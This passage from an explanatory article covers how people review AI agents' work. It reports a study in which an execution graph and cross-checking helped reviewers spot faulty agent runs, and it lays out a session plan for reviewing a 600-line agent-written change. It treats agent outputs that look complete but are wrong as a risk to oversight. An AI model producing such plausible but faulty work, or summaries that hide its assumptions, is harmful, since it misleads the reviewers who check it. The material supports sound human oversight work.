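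The difference between the two conditions was statistically significant, but its size is very uncertain. In the researchers' model, the odds of a correct verdict were about 14 times higher with the graph, and a 95% confidence interval calculated from their figures runs from about 2 to 100 times higher.

Every run was faulty, so the results don't show whether the graph helped people tell faulty runs from correct ones or only made them more willing to reject any run. If people without the graph would have rejected 5% of correct runs, greater suspicion alone could raise detection from 30% to 65%, but it would also raise rejections of correct runs to about 23%. Suspicion probably isn't the whole explanation, because people with the graph also answered 82% of questions about the agent's process correctly, against 57% for people without it. A test that included correct runs would show how much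 of the gain came from suspicion.

How people checked also mattered. Wu and colleagues called it "cross-checking" when people compared one source of evidence with another, such as the prompt with the output.

| How people checked | Correct verdicts without the graph | Correct verdicts with the graph |
|---|---|---|
| With cross-checking | 6 of 10 | 11 of 13 |
| Without cross-checking | 1 of 13 | 4 of 10 |

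Someone who looks only at the output can easily mistake a complete result for a correct one. One participant saw three CVs in the folder and three rows in the sheet, and assumed the agent had done its job. But participants chose whether to cross-check, and the more careful or knowledgeable ones may have done it more often, so telling everyone to cross-check might help less than the table suggests.

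The results are more promising than those for the combined Magentic-UI interface, which did not increase the number of wrong answers people recognised. But participants in both studies reviewed the work without a break, so neither study shows whether the display would help someone returning to a review they had left halfway through.

A written record of requirements, assumptions and open checks could make cross-checking easier to resume. Mira's might look like this when the phone rings:

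| Requirement or assumption | Evidence so far | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Each link works only once | Read the check in the fourth file | Two requests at the same moment |
| A link expires after an hour | Tested at 59 and 61 minutes | Nothing |
| The agent assumed one email address per user | Not in the specification | Ask the product team |

The last column matters most because it keeps a half-finished check from looking finished. An agent could draft the list, but Mira should fill in the evidence herself, because the ticks in the Magentic-UI study may have caused misplaced confidence. Keeping the record takes time, and a reviewer who copies rows from the agent's summary will also copy the agent's misunderstandings.

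### A 600-line change over one day

Suppose the password-reset change has 600 lines and Mira has no free period longer than 35 minutes. At 400 lines an hour, which is slower than the fastest pace the Cisco study supports, she needs 90 minutes just to read it. She could divide the work into the steps below, where "untested" means that the step is inferred from the ways reviews fail and no known experiment has tested it.

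| Time | Step | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 (15 minutes) | Keep one version fixed for review and put the agent's later changes in a separate pull request | Tested elsewhere: changed cues made puzzles harder to resume |
| | List the requirements and the agent's assumptions | Tested on agent review, with mixed results |
| | Divide the change into three units of about 200 lines, by requirement where possible | Tested elsewhere for simpler tasks; dividing code by requirement is untested |
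| 10:30, 13:00 and 15:00 (35 minutes each) | Hold notifications until the unit is finished, except for urgent ones | Tested elsewhere: less frustration, unknown effect on detection |
| | Read the last note and the record of recent activity, then retrace a few lines before going on | Tested elsewhere: activity records helped programmers finish, and a ten-second pause reduced errors in data entry |
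| | Compare each requirement with the code and with the result of a test | Tested on agent review: associated with correct verdicts, but people chose whether to do it |
| | Write down the next action and any open doubt before leaving | Tested elsewhere: preparation sped up the return to a puzzle |
| 16:30 (30 minutes) | Trace each requirement through all three units | Untested |
| | Settle the open checks, and approve only if none remain | Untested |

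Each of the three middle sessions has two minutes for getting back into the review, 30 for reading and three for notes. The whole review takes two and a half hours, about 15 minutes more than it would in one sitting. Nobody has tested the full routine.

The last session is the easiest to cancel, because by then Mira has read every line and the change looks finished. But in that session she would send two reset requests at the same moment and find that both succeed. If she has a meeting during that half hour, she should leave the pull request open until the morning.
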